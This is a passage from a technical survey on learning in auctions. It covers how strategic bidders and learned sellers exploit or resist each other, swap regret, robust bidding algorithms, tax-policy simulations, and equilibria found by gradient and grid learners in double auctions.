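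With unrestricted strategies, a bidder faces the same problem as in a first-price auction, with virtual values in place of bids. The bidder can choose the virtual value h that the seller assigns to it at each value v, and on average it pays h when it wins. If the rival's virtual value is half its value, the bidder wins with probability 2h and earns 2h(v − h), which is largest at h = v/2. The strategy β(v) = (v + 1)/4 produces this virtual value, since (v + 1)/4 − (1 − v)/4 = v/2.

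At this equilibrium no virtual value is negative, so the item always sells. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which averages 1/3.

| Bidders' strategies | Chance of a sale | Utility per bidder | Revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3/4 | 1/12 (0.083) | 5/12 (0.417) | 7/12 |
| Linear equilibrium, 5v/14 | 3/4 | 73/336 (0.217) | 25/168 (0.149) | 7/12 |
| Unrestricted equilibrium, (v + 1)/4 | 1 | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/3 (0.333) | 2/3 |

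Both bidders are worse off when they can use richer strategies. With linear shading, each bidder stays out of the auction whenever its value is below 1/2, so the other often wins at the low reserve of 5/28. If only one bidder switched to its best unrestricted strategy, its utility would rise from 0.217 to 0.281. But when both switch, they compete at all values and each get 0.167.

A seller that learns its rules from the bids does poorly against bidders like these. When their strategies are unrestricted, it earns exactly what it would have earned from truthful bidders in a second-price auction without a reserve. When they use linear shading, it earns less than half of that.

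### What the pseudo-gradient experiments show

Hu and colleagues had two linear-shading bidders learn with the same algorithm, and compared PG with seven alternatives, including LOLA and SOS, the opponent-shaping methods from the previous section. Most of the alternatives moved towards truthful bidding. The alternatives that predicted the other players' updates earned the bidders more but were somewhat unstable. PG settled close to 5/14, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from a small reserve price built into the seller.

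By the theorem behind PG, a single PG bidder facing static rivals converges to its best strategy if its simulation returns the seller's true optimum and it tries infinitely many directions. The theorem also establishes that if all bidders use PG, the equilibrium of the bidders' game is the only stable point, but it does not guarantee that learning reaches this equilibrium from every starting point.

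There is less evidence about the unrestricted equilibrium. For richer strategies, Hu and colleagues use a network called Bid Net, which never bids above the bidder's value. The equilibrium bid, (v + 1)/4, is above the value when v is below 1/3, so Bid Net cannot represent that equilibrium. They also tested Bid Net with one strategic bidder at a time. Against a truthful rival, PG earned 0.20 with Bid Net and 0.18 with linear shading, while a direct-gradient learner earned 0.09. Against a rival that was learning by LOLA, PG earned 0.31 with Bid Net.

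A bidder that anticipates the seller can evidently still do badly if its search goes wrong. With two truthful rivals, PG with linear shading earned 0.04, less than the 0.057 it would have earned by bidding truthfully and far below the 0.101 available from the best linear factor.

### Training a seller to resist manipulation

RegretNet trains against a kind of adversary, a search for the best false report in every sampled sale. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) turns this search into a second learner. Its system, ALGnet, has an auctioneer network that sets the rules and a misreporter network that maps true values to the most profitable false reports. The misreporter takes several gradient steps on the bidders' utility for each step by the auctioneer.

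Part of the motivation was RegretNet's sensitivity to its penalty schedule. When Rahme and colleagues took the schedule tuned for one bidder and two items and applied it to five bidders and ten items, revenue fell from 6.749 to 4.768. ALGnet does without a schedule. If P is total revenue and R total regret, the auctioneer minimises

−(√P − √R) + R.

The formula comes from a theorem that a one-bidder auction with revenue P and regret R can be converted into one with no regret and revenue (√P − √R)². An auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 converts to one with revenue 0.75, while an auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 converts to one with revenue 0.81, so the second is better. Whether the theorem extends to several bidders is an open question, but the objective works in practice. ALGnet matched or slightly exceeded RegretNet's revenue in all five settings that Rahme and colleagues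 compared.

The two networks play a game that is not zero-sum, and the paper does not prove that their learning converges. To speed up training, Rahme and colleagues often reset the misreporter to random weights early on. They also made the value distribution drift during training, and ALGnet kept adapting to it. But that drift followed a fixed schedule, and a strategic bidder would choose the drift to benefit itself.

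The misreporter in ALGnet follows the direct gradient, so it exploits the current rules but ignores how its reports will affect later rules. Resisting it therefore makes the seller's auction incentive compatible within a round, but doesn't protect the seller from bidders who misreport to influence the rules of later rounds.

Even the protection within a round can be weaker than it looks. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) re-examined RegretNet, ALGnet and two later designs and found that several of them understated their regret, particularly in auctions with multiple items. A gradient search for a bidder's most profitable false report can stop at a much less profitable one, which makes the auction appear safer than it is. Some of the reported revenue may therefore come from violations that the search missed. But the single-item RegretNet auctions trained for *Extending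 Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) all passed a formal check with a tolerance of 0.0001.

To define resistance to manipulation across rounds, Nedelec and colleagues call a seller's learning algorithm ε-robust if no strategy by the manipulating bidder can push revenue more than ε below its level under truthful bidding, for any value distribution in a given class. MyersonNet with two uniform bidders is not ε-robust for any ε below about 0.11, since linear shading reduced its revenue from 0.417 to 0.304.

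They suggest adding robustness as a constraint to a penalty method like RegretNet's, but leave this for later work. It would take a lot of computation, because each evaluation of the constraint would require training a bidder against a seller that retrains. In February 2026, An and Du still listed designing provably robust seller-side learning as an open problem in the field. Until someone solves it, a seller that expects strategic bidders may do better with fixed rules than with rules fitted to their bids.

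### Designers and participants in tax simulations

Economists have built similar two-sided simulations in which a government learns a tax policy while taxpayers learn how to respond. Rawat (2026) reviews this work in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Its starting point is the AI Economist, a 2022 system by Zheng and colleagues in which the government and the taxpayers both learn by PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The taxpayers maximise their after-tax income minus a penalty for their labour. The government announces tax brackets for each tax period and maximises a measure of social welfare.

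Training both levels at once is unstable because each learner's problem changes whenever the other updates. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues trained the workers on random taxes before the planner began to learn, and phased in labour costs and then taxes. They also gave the planner an entropy bonus, which kept its tax rates varied. The workers therefore learned to respond to many possible tax schedules, and the planner could learn what would happen if it changed its rates. MyersonNet's bidders in the experiments above had no such preparation.

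In a one-period economy where Saez's formula gives the optimal tax, the learned schedule matched the formula to within statistical noise. In a more complex economy with four workers, the learned schedule beat a version of the formula by 8 per cent on one welfare measure and 12 per cent on another. High-skilled workers also learned to shift income between tax periods to reduce their tax bills, much as a bidder bids below their true value today to lower tomorrow's reserve price. The largest runs took several thousand GPU-hours.

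Rawat describes a 2022 model by Curry and colleagues in which 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government all learn by PPO. The learners failed to find any interesting behaviour without a curriculum that introduced the consumers, firms and government in stages. Staged training led to several quite different approximate equilibria in one version of the model, so convergence in that version does not imply a unique outcome.

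A 2025 study by Mi and colleagues sets an explicit order of play in which the government leads and 1,000 households follow. The households train under a fixed tax policy until they have nearly reached their best responses, and then the government improves the policy while the households' strategies stay fixed. Each household responds to a summary of the whole population rather than to each other household individually, which keeps the computation manageable. Removing either the leader-follower structure or this summary reduced welfare or made training less stable.

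During training, the most anyone could gain by deviating fell steadily, which Rawat takes as a sign of convergence to an approximate equilibrium. This evidence has the same weakness as RegretNet's regret, because a learned deviation may not be the best one. Mi and colleagues also report GDP per person four times as high as under the Saez formula. A gain that large probably reflects the simulated economy more than what a real government could expect.

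## Sellers that exploit a learning buyer

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can choose rules that exploit the buyer's algorithm, just as bidders who know how a seller learns can push its prices down. Sellers often have this knowledge. For example, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan point out in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) that an advertising platform may have designed the software that bids in its auctions.

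*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest case, in which one seller faces one buyer for T rounds. The buyer's value is drawn independently each round from a known distribution, and the seller can change the rules every round. The buyer bids with a no-regret algorithm, which means its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. It ignores how its bids affect later rules.

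The seller can earn the Myerson revenue against any such buyer. With one buyer, this is the revenue from the best fixed price. The seller earns it by posting that price in every round, because the buyer learns to accept whenever its value exceeds the price. The question is whether a seller that plans ahead can earn more.

### Early bargains and later overpaying

Whether a seller can exploit a learning buyer depends on the buyer's algorithm. Braverman and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if it rarely chooses an action that has earned much less than the best one so far. Formally, if an action's total payoff trails the best total by more than γT, the algorithm chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each action exponentially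 with its past payoff. A buyer with private values usually runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each value.

In an example from the same paper, the buyer's value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages to 1/2. The most a seller can earn with a fixed price is 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn that amount.

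The planning seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A buyer who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A buyer who bids 1 gets the item, which is free in rounds 1 to 600 and costs 1 in rounds 601 to 1,200. The table shows how much the buyer would have earned at each value by bidding 1 in every round.

| Value | Total after round 600 | After round 800 | After round 1,200 | Rounds in which the buyer bids 1 |
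|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | 0 | −300 | 1–800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 200 | 0 | all |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | all |

In round 601 the price jumps to 1, but bidding 1 has still earned the buyer more so far at every value, so the buyer keeps bidding 1. When its value is 1/4, it overpays by 3/4 each time until its early gains run out at round 800. When its value is 1/2, the gains last until the end. The seller earns 1 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and an average of 1/2 in each later round, for a total of 400.

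The buyer has no regret in the technical sense. At values of 1/4 and 1/2 it ends with nothing, but always bidding 0 would also have left it with nothing. At a value of 1/2 it would have done better by copying its own behaviour at a value of 1/4 and stopping at round 800, but ordinary regret is measured only against fixed bids.

When the buyer has more bids to choose from, the seller can time the cheap and expensive periods so that the buyer purchases in nearly every round but keeps almost none of the value. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the buyer's full expected value, which would be 600 in this example. The same auction works for every value distribution and every mean-based algorithm. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extend the result to several buyers with the same value distribution.

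A seller that only takes gradient steps would not find this scheme. Once the buyer has decided to bid 1, a higher price earns more in that round, so the direct gradient raises the price from the start, whereas the scheme requires 600 rounds without revenue. A seller that adjusts a fixed price and measures revenue after the buyer has fully adapted would not find it either, because no fixed price earns more than 300. The scheme earns the extra 100 by changing the price faster than the buyer's averages adjust.

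The scheme also depends on a buyer willing to bid 1 for an item worth 1/4. In a first-price auction, bidding above one's value never helps, and a buyer that rules it out is harder to exploit, though not immune. Suppose the seller in the example runs a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 for 400 rounds and 1/4 for the remaining 800. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it lowers its bid as soon as the reserve falls. When its value is 1, it has already gained 200 from bidding 1/2 by the time the reserve falls, and the total gain from bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up until the last round, so it pays 1/2 throughout. The seller earns 350.

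Braverman and colleagues show that falling reserves of this kind are the best a seller can do against a mean-based buyer that never overbids. For some value distributions, the seller earns many times the Myerson revenue but only a small fraction of the buyer's total value.

### Manipulability and swap regret

The same problem arises outside auctions. A leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to one strategy. For a seller facing one buyer, this is the Myerson revenue. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader playing against it can earn more than the leader's Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

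*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a small game to prove that mean-based algorithms can be manipulated. In this version of the game, each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's.

| Planner's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the planner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the planner loses 2. If the planner plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it a positive average payoff. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

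Now the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0, so a mean-based learner plays Left. Left's total falls to zero by round 550, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would earn the learner 1 per round against Bottom, but Middle's total does not climb from −500 back to zero until the final round. The planner collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

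The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because its total payoff is zero and no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret is large. To compute swap regret, choose a replacement π(b) for each action b, and add up what the learner would have gained by making those replacements in every round:

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [u(π(bₜ), aₜ) − u(bₜ, aₜ)],

where u is the learner's payoff and aₜ and bₜ are the planner's and learner's actions in round t. Here, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner 450.

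Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round vanishes, a planner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that the action in each group was close to a best response to the planner's average play in that group. The planner could have obtained nearly the same payoff by committing to that average, so it earned at most about its Stackelberg value in each group. Hartline shows that in some games even a tiny swap regret lets the planner gain a great deal, so it may take very many rounds before the learner is protected.

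If the learner has only two actions, low regret already implies low swap regret. But a buyer with private values needs a stronger condition, because it must also avoid regret for not having imitated its behaviour at other values. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that, at each value, does nearly as well as if it had imitated its own behaviour at any lower value. In their example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would therefore also stop at round 800 or earlier. These comparisons are the same constraints that an incentive-compatible auction must satisfy, so the seller can earn at most the Myerson revenue plus an amount per round that shrinks to zero.

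Kumar and colleagues calculate that, with continuous values, the regret of the algorithm that provides this protection grows as T^(7/8), compared with √T for the best algorithms. They also find that the algorithm needs more computation per auction as T grows.

### Why gradient ascent differs

After a price rise, a buyer using gradient ascent can stop bidding much sooner than one using a mean-based algorithm. In the auction with the free first half, suppose the buyer adjusts its probability of bidding 1 separately at each value, with a step size of 0.05. At a value of 1/2, the probability rises by 0.025 per round while the item is free, reaching its maximum of 1 after 40 rounds. When the price becomes 1, the probability falls by the same amount each round and reaches zero 40 rounds later.

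This speed depends on how the buyer handles the limit. A buyer using lazy projection, which is mean-based, keeps adding up gradients beyond 1 and applies the limit only when it bids. After 600 free rounds its running total is 15, so it keeps bidding 1 with certainty for another 560 rounds, and the seller earns about 390 over the 1,200 rounds. A buyer using agile projection resets to the limit at every step. The seller then earns about 160, less than the 300 from a fixed price, because it gave the item away for half the game and got little in return.

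Agile gradient ascent may defeat one scheme and still be exploited by another. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example of a game in which a planner exploits gradient ascent. A guarantee against exploitation in auctions therefore has to use a property specific to auctions.

### From bids to quantiles

Kumar and colleagues find it by describing the buyer's strategy in different coordinates. They study first-price auctions with K positive bids b₁, …, b_K, spaced ε apart. The buyer knows its own value distribution F and, after each auction, learns the lowest bid that would have won, which may be the reserve price or a rival's bid.

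A strategy that bids more at higher values is a list of thresholds: the buyer bids at least bⱼ when its value exceeds vⱼ. Expected utility is not generally concave in the thresholds, so gradient ascent on them has no standard guarantee. Kumar and colleagues replace each threshold with the probability of bidding at least bⱼ,

pⱼ = 1 − F(vⱼ).

If the lowest winning bid is bᵢ, the buyer's expected utility is the total value from the top share pᵢ of its values, minus its expected payment of bᵢpᵢ + ε Σⱼ﹥ᵢ pⱼ. The payment is linear in these probabilities, and the total value rises more slowly as pᵢ grows because each increase adds lower values. Utility is therefore concave for any value distribution.

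The gradient is zero for bids below bᵢ, which lose anyway. For bids above bᵢ it is −ε, the cost of bidding one step more than necessary. At bᵢ it is F⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) − bᵢ, the lowest value at which the buyer currently bids enough to win, minus the price. After each auction the buyer takes a step of size η along this gradient and then moves to the nearest permitted strategy.

With η = √(K/(2T)), Kumar and colleagues prove that

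expected total revenue ≤ T · max over r of r(1 − F(r)) + √(2KT),

however the seller varies its reserve and even if it knows the buyer's algorithm. With uniform values, 100 positive bids and a million auctions, the seller can average at most 0.264 per auction, against a Myerson revenue of 0.25. The buyer's regret is at most 2√(2KT), and no algorithm can improve on the √T growth.

The idea of the proof is clearest in continuous time. Let Φ be half the sum of the squared probabilities pⱼ². As the buyer follows its gradient, Φ changes at the rate

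dΦ/dt = pᵢ(F⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) − bᵢ) − ε Σⱼ﹥ᵢ pⱼ.

Adding the seller's revenue, bᵢpᵢ + ε Σⱼ﹥ᵢ pⱼ, leaves only pᵢF⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). This is what the seller would earn from a posted price that the buyer accepts with probability pᵢ, so it can't exceed the Myerson revenue. The seller can therefore earn more than the Myerson revenue only while Φ falls, that is, while the buyer lowers its bids. To do so again, the seller must first get the buyer to raise its bids, which costs at least as much as the seller then gains.

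Kumar and colleagues compare the two kinds of buyer when the chance of a value above x is 1/(8x), for x from 1/8 to nearly 1, so any fixed price in this range earns about 1/8 on average. The seller sets a reserve of 1/4 for the first half of the auctions and 1/8 for the second half. A mean-based buyer with a value above 1/2 bids 1/4 to the end, and the seller averages at least 9/64, which is 12.5% more than the Myerson revenue of 1/8. The gradient learner lowers its bid after about √T auctions at the lower reserve, which brings the seller's average back to 1/8.

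The mean-based buyer in this example could gain by misreporting its value to its own software. If it reported a value near 1/4 whenever its true value was above 1/2, the software would lower its bids in time. A second algorithm in the same paper removes almost all the gain from misreporting. The algorithm does not need to know F, because it runs the same updates as if values were uniform, and it limits the seller to about the optimal revenue even when every buyer uses it. But the bounds grow with the highest density of the value distribution, so they are weak when values are tightly clustered.

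A seller facing such buyers has little reason to keep changing its reserve. If it posts the Myerson reserve permanently, a single buyer faces a fixed environment and can learn its best bid. The theorem limits revenue but does not require bids or reserves to converge.

### Other algorithms in the same coordinates

Two papers from 2026 show that gradient ascent is not essential, as long as the buyer learns in terms of these probabilities. In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the cancellation in the proof above to show that the seller's revenue exceeds the Myerson level by at most −∇u · p, where ∇u is the gradient of the buyer's payoff and p is the buyer's current strategy. This is how much better always bidding zero would have done than the current strategy if the payoff were linear with that gradient. Summed over all rounds,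 it is at most the buyer's linearised regret, which is regret computed from these linear payoffs instead of the true ones. Any algorithm that keeps linearised regret low therefore protects the buyer.

Even multiplicative weights qualifies, although it is a standard example of a manipulable algorithm, because here it receives different feedback. When the buyer runs a separate copy for each value, every free item adds to the score of a high bid. In the new coordinates, the gradient at a constant reserve shrinks to zero as the buyer learns to bid the reserve at every value above it, so the high bid's score stops growing.

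A seller can still exploit a buyer with low ordinary regret. Cai and colleagues construct a buyer that does better than every fixed strategy while the seller still earns more than the Myerson revenue, both by amounts proportional to T. They also use multiplicative weights to improve the bounds on regret and excess revenue from √(TK) to √(T log K), which matters when the grid of bids is fine. Another of their algorithms limits the excess revenue to a constant. A buyer that does not know its value distribution can estimate a slightly pessimistic one from past values, without requiring a bound on the distribution's density.

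*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for any number of bidders and for rules that can change every round. Under these rules, a higher bid must never lower the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves meet both conditions, as does the auction with the free first half. If every bidder feeds these gradients to a no-regret algorithm, the seller's total revenue is at most T times the revenue of the Myerson auction, plus the sum of the algorithms' regrets.

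For the proof, Zhao constructs a second auction in each round that gives the item to the same bidder as the real one but charges the payments that make truthful reporting optimal. Its revenue can't exceed that of the Myerson auction, and the bidders' linearised regret bounds the difference between its revenue and the real auction's. Each bidder must know its own value distribution and find out what every possible bid would have won and cost, which is more than many real auctions disclose.

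### Buyers with budgets

Advertisers usually have budgets, which link one auction to the next. Fikioris and colleagues study this case in second-price auctions where the planner is a rival bidder rather than the seller. Both bidders want as much total value as their budgets allow. The learner bids a multiple of its value and adjusts the multiple after each auction, in proportion to how far its spending was above or below its target. Large advertising platforms use similar rules.

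Even without exploiting the learner, a planner with a budget may do better by overspending for part of the game and underspending for the rest than by using a single strategy throughout. Fikioris and colleagues therefore define a budgeted Stackelberg value that allows the planner two such phases. They prove that the planner can exceed this value by at most order T^(2/3) over the whole game, even if it changes its strategy constantly.

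The result assumes that the learner's value, whenever it is positive, is not tiny compared with the rival's. Without this assumption, the planner's gain can grow almost in proportion to T, because the planner can exploit periods when the learner is still adjusting. The result extends to first-price auctions only if the learner is restricted to bidding a multiple of its value.

### Gradient ascent in ordinary coordinates

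The most obvious way to apply gradient ascent to bidding is to keep a separate probability distribution over bids for each value and update each one independently. The buyer that avoided exploitation in the auction with the free first half did this with two bids. No one has yet proved whether such a buyer resists every planning seller in the original setting of Braverman and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues considered this version and doubted that a simple argument could settle the question. Agile projection suggests that the buyer might be robust, since old bargains quickly lose their influence, but the game in which a planner exploits gradient ascent shows that quick forgetting is not always enough.

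The policy-gradient bidders of the earlier sections are even further from the proven cases. Their expected utility need not be concave in the shading factor or network weights they adjust, and they estimate their gradients from noisy samples. If a seller knows that a buyer uses such a method, the buyer has no guarantee that its payments will stay near the Myerson level.

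## Buyers and sellers who both submit offers

The sellers in the previous section profited by changing the rules while the buyer was still learning. On a stock or commodity exchange, neither side can do this, because the matching rule is fixed and each trader can change only its own offers.

The simplest such market is the k-double auction with one buyer and one seller. The buyer has a private value v and the seller a private cost c. They submit a bid b and an ask s at the same time. If b is at least s, they trade at the price kb + (1 − k)s, where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. When k = 0, the ask is the price, so the buyer faces a posted price and does best to bid its value. When k = 1/2, the price is halfway between the two offers, so both sides gain by shading their offers, and some profitable trades fail.

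Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the ranges of the buyer's possible values and the seller's possible costs overlap, no mechanism can complete every profitable trade while also making truthful reports optimal, leaving neither trader worse off than without trade, and using no outside money.

### The linear equilibrium

Let v and c be independent and uniform on [0, 1], with k = 1/2. Suppose the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so that its asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12 with density 3/2. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins some extra trades worth v − b each, at the rate 3/2. It also pays half the increase on the trades it would have made anyway, which have probability (3/2)(b − 1/4). The two effects balance where v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so the best bid is

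b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for the seller gives back the ask 2c/3 + 1/4, so these strategies form an equilibrium. (A buyer with a value below 1/4 cannot trade profitably, and neither can a seller with a cost above 3/4, so their exact offers don't matter as long as they cause no extra trades.)

The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. A surplus of size d has density 1 − d, so the expected gains from trade are

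∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

If every profitable trade took place, the integral's lower limit would be 0 and its value would be 1/6. The traders therefore realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent, which is the most that any equilibrium of this auction can achieve.

### A continuum of other equilibria

In a one-step equilibrium, the traders use a single price *a*. The buyer bids *a* if its value is at least *a*, and otherwise bids 0. The seller asks *a* if its cost is at most *a*, and otherwise asks 1. Against this seller, a bid below *a* buys nothing, and a bid slightly above *a* only raises the price. Any *a* between 0 and 1 gives such an equilibrium.

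There are also equilibria with more steps. For example, suppose the seller asks 0.4 at costs up to 0.3, 0.6 at costs up to 0.6, and 1 above that. The buyer's best reply is to bid 0.4 at values from 0.4 to 0.7, and 0.6 at higher values. At a value of 0.7, the buyer earns 0.09 with either bid, because the higher bid lets it trade twice as often but at higher prices.

| Equilibrium | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Total |
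|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Two steps, at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.135 |
| One step at 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| One step at 1/3 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| One step at 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.080 |
| Buyer always bids 0, seller always asks 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another family of equilibria consists of smooth curves in which the buyer's strategy mirrors the seller's. The cost at which the seller asks exactly 1/2 identifies each member and can be anything between 0 and 1/2. This cost is 3/8 in the linear equilibrium. The gains from trade in this family range from zero to 9/64.

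We could therefore conclude little about this market from a proof that learning converges to some equilibrium, since the limit could be the best possible outcome or no trade at all. The traders may also prefer different equilibria, since the buyer earns more in the one-step equilibrium at 1/3 than in the linear equilibrium. If they learn strategies from different equilibria, they may never trade, as when the buyer has learned to bid 0.5 and the seller has learned to ask 0.6.

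### Gradient learning with straight-line strategies

Bichler, Kohring and colleagues (2023) studied gradient learners in this auction in *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*. Their theory restricts both traders to straight-line strategies because, as Kohring (2024) explains in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria*, one can't examine the properties of expected utility that a convergence proof needs without knowing the form of the strategies.

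Let the buyer bid mv + t and the seller ask nc + r, and let D = m + t − r be the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. Provided that the seller's lowest ask is at least the buyer's lowest bid, and its highest ask at least the buyer's highest bid, the formulas in the paper simplify for k = 1/2 to

U_B = D²[3m(1 − r) − D(1 + 3m/2)] / (6m²n),

U_S = D²[3n(m + t) − D(1 + 3n/2)] / (6mn²).

When both traders make truthful offers (m = n = 1 and t = r = 0), each earns 1/12, or about 0.083. But the buyer's direct gradient in t at that point is −1/4, so the buyer lowers its bids, and the seller likewise raises its asks. At the linear equilibrium, each earns 9/128, or about 0.070.

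Many convergence theorems assume that a game is monotone, meaning that the change in the players' gradients between any two points, multiplied by the change in their strategies, is never positive. Bichler and colleagues give a counterexample in which the buyer bids 0.08v + 0.171 throughout, while the seller moves from asking 0.26c + 0.199 to asking 0.25c + 0.200. The product is about +0.0000012. Only the seller's strategy changes, so the violation occurs because the seller's payoff is not concave in the seller's own strategy there. The violation is tiny and far from the equilibrium, but theorems that need monotonicity everywhere still do not apply to this game.

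Bichler and colleagues prove that two risk-neutral traders with straight-line strategies converge exponentially fast to the linear equilibrium if they follow exact gradients, use a small enough step size, and start close enough to the equilibrium. The proof applies the eigenvalue test to the game Jacobian, here a 4×4 matrix with one row and column for each slope and intercept. Its eigenvalues are about −0.06, −0.07, −1.40 and −2.90. Because all four are real and negative, the traders approach the equilibrium without circling it if their step size is small enough. Any step size below about 0.69 gives convergence. Progress is slow in directions where a trader's line gets steeper while its intercept falls, because such changes barely affect the trader's payoff. With a step size of 0.5, the slowest part of the error takes about 23 steps to halve.

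The theorem does not specify how close the starting point must be. The researchers also checked the eigenvalues for k from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the linear equilibrium passed the test at every value.

### SODA: learning on a grid

The experiments compare two algorithms. One is NPGA, which estimates gradients by adding noise to the weights of a neural network. The buyer and the seller each train their own network, since they face different problems. The other is Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging (SODA), which Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022) introduced in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*. It makes no assumption about the shape of a strategy:

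1. Divide the possible values and the possible offers into 64 intervals each. A trader's strategy is a table with a probability for every combination of value and offer.
2. For each combination, compute the exact expected payoff against the other trader's current table.
3. Multiply these payoffs by a step size and add them to a running total for each combination.
4. At each value, give every offer a probability proportional to the exponential of its total, and repeat.

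Both traders do this at the same time. The procedure is a version of multiplicative weights, with a separate copy for each value.

A trader's expected utility is linear in its own table, so the table cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. If the tables settle on a single offer at each value, those offers must form an equilibrium of the game on the grid. Otherwise some other offer would keep earning more, and its running total would eventually overtake that of the chosen offer. NPGA has no such guarantee, so its users have to test afterwards whether a trader could gain by deviating.

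SODA is also much faster than NPGA with two traders, taking 0.001 seconds per iteration against 0.363. But each additional trader multiplies the number of combinations SODA must evaluate by 64, so with four traders it takes 2.28 seconds per iteration against 0.56 for NPGA.

### Which equilibrium the algorithms find

Each algorithm ran ten times from each kind of start, for up to 2,000 iterations. The table gives the same measures of error and lost utility as the earlier tests of NPGA, with the linear equilibrium as the benchmark.

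| Algorithm and start | Buyer's error | Seller's error | Buyer's loss | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPGA, truthful offers | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| SODA, near the linear equilibrium | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| SODA, random | 0.073 | 0.073 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

NPGA found the linear equilibrium every time. From random starts, SODA found step functions with very few steps, and their position varied with the start and even the step size. The losses of about 4 per cent measure how badly a strategy from one equilibrium does against an opponent from another, so they do not mean that SODA failed to find an equilibrium.

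The difference comes partly from how each algorithm represents a strategy. NPGA's network is a continuous function of the value, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep slope, and any change in its weights moves the offers at many neighbouring values together. SODA adjusts the offer at each value separately. If the seller's random table puts extra weight on an ask of 0.6, a bid of 0.6 wins noticeably more often than a slightly lower one, so buyers with many different values start bidding 0.6. Sellers then have more reason to ask exactly 0.6, and the cluster probably grows until it becomes a step. Economists had already shown that equilibria with a finite number of steps are robust to small perturbations, which suggests that learners near such an equilibrium converge to it.

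SODA stays close to the linear equilibrium when it starts there, so the grid alone does not produce large steps. The representation limits which equilibria a learner can reach, and the starting point affects which of these it reaches. The reported NPGA runs in this auction all began with truthful offers, so they don't show whether NPGA would also find the linear equilibrium from a random start or might settle on one of the less efficient smooth curves.

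### Other distributions and risk aversion

When values and costs follow a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 5, nobody has a formula for the equilibrium, so Bichler and colleagues estimated how much each trader could gain by switching to its best reply. For SODA the gain was 0.1 per cent of utility, and the limits were again step functions that depended on the starting point. For NPGA it was 3.0 per cent for the buyer and 3.4 per cent for the seller. Part of NPGA's figure is probably measurement error, because the estimate was still 2.4 per cent under a mechanism where truthful offers are optimal and NPGA started from them.

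Risk aversion makes the market more efficient. Suppose each trader's utility is its profit raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, where a lower ρ means more risk aversion. A trader that shades its offer risks losing the whole trade for a slightly better price, so a more risk-averse trader shades less. In the linear equilibrium, trade requires a surplus of at least 1/(2 · 2^(1/ρ)). This minimum is 1/4 for risk-neutral traders (ρ = 1) and 1/8 at ρ = 1/2, where the traders realise about 96 per cent of the possible gains.

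| ρ | NPGA's error | SODA's error (random start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The errors given are for the buyer, and the seller's are almost the same. As risk aversion increases, SODA's strategies have more steps and come closer to the straight line. NPGA becomes less accurate at ρ = 0.1, where a large profit is worth hardly more than a small one and the gradient carries little information. Its loss against the linear equilibrium is still at most 1.4 per cent.

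### More than two traders

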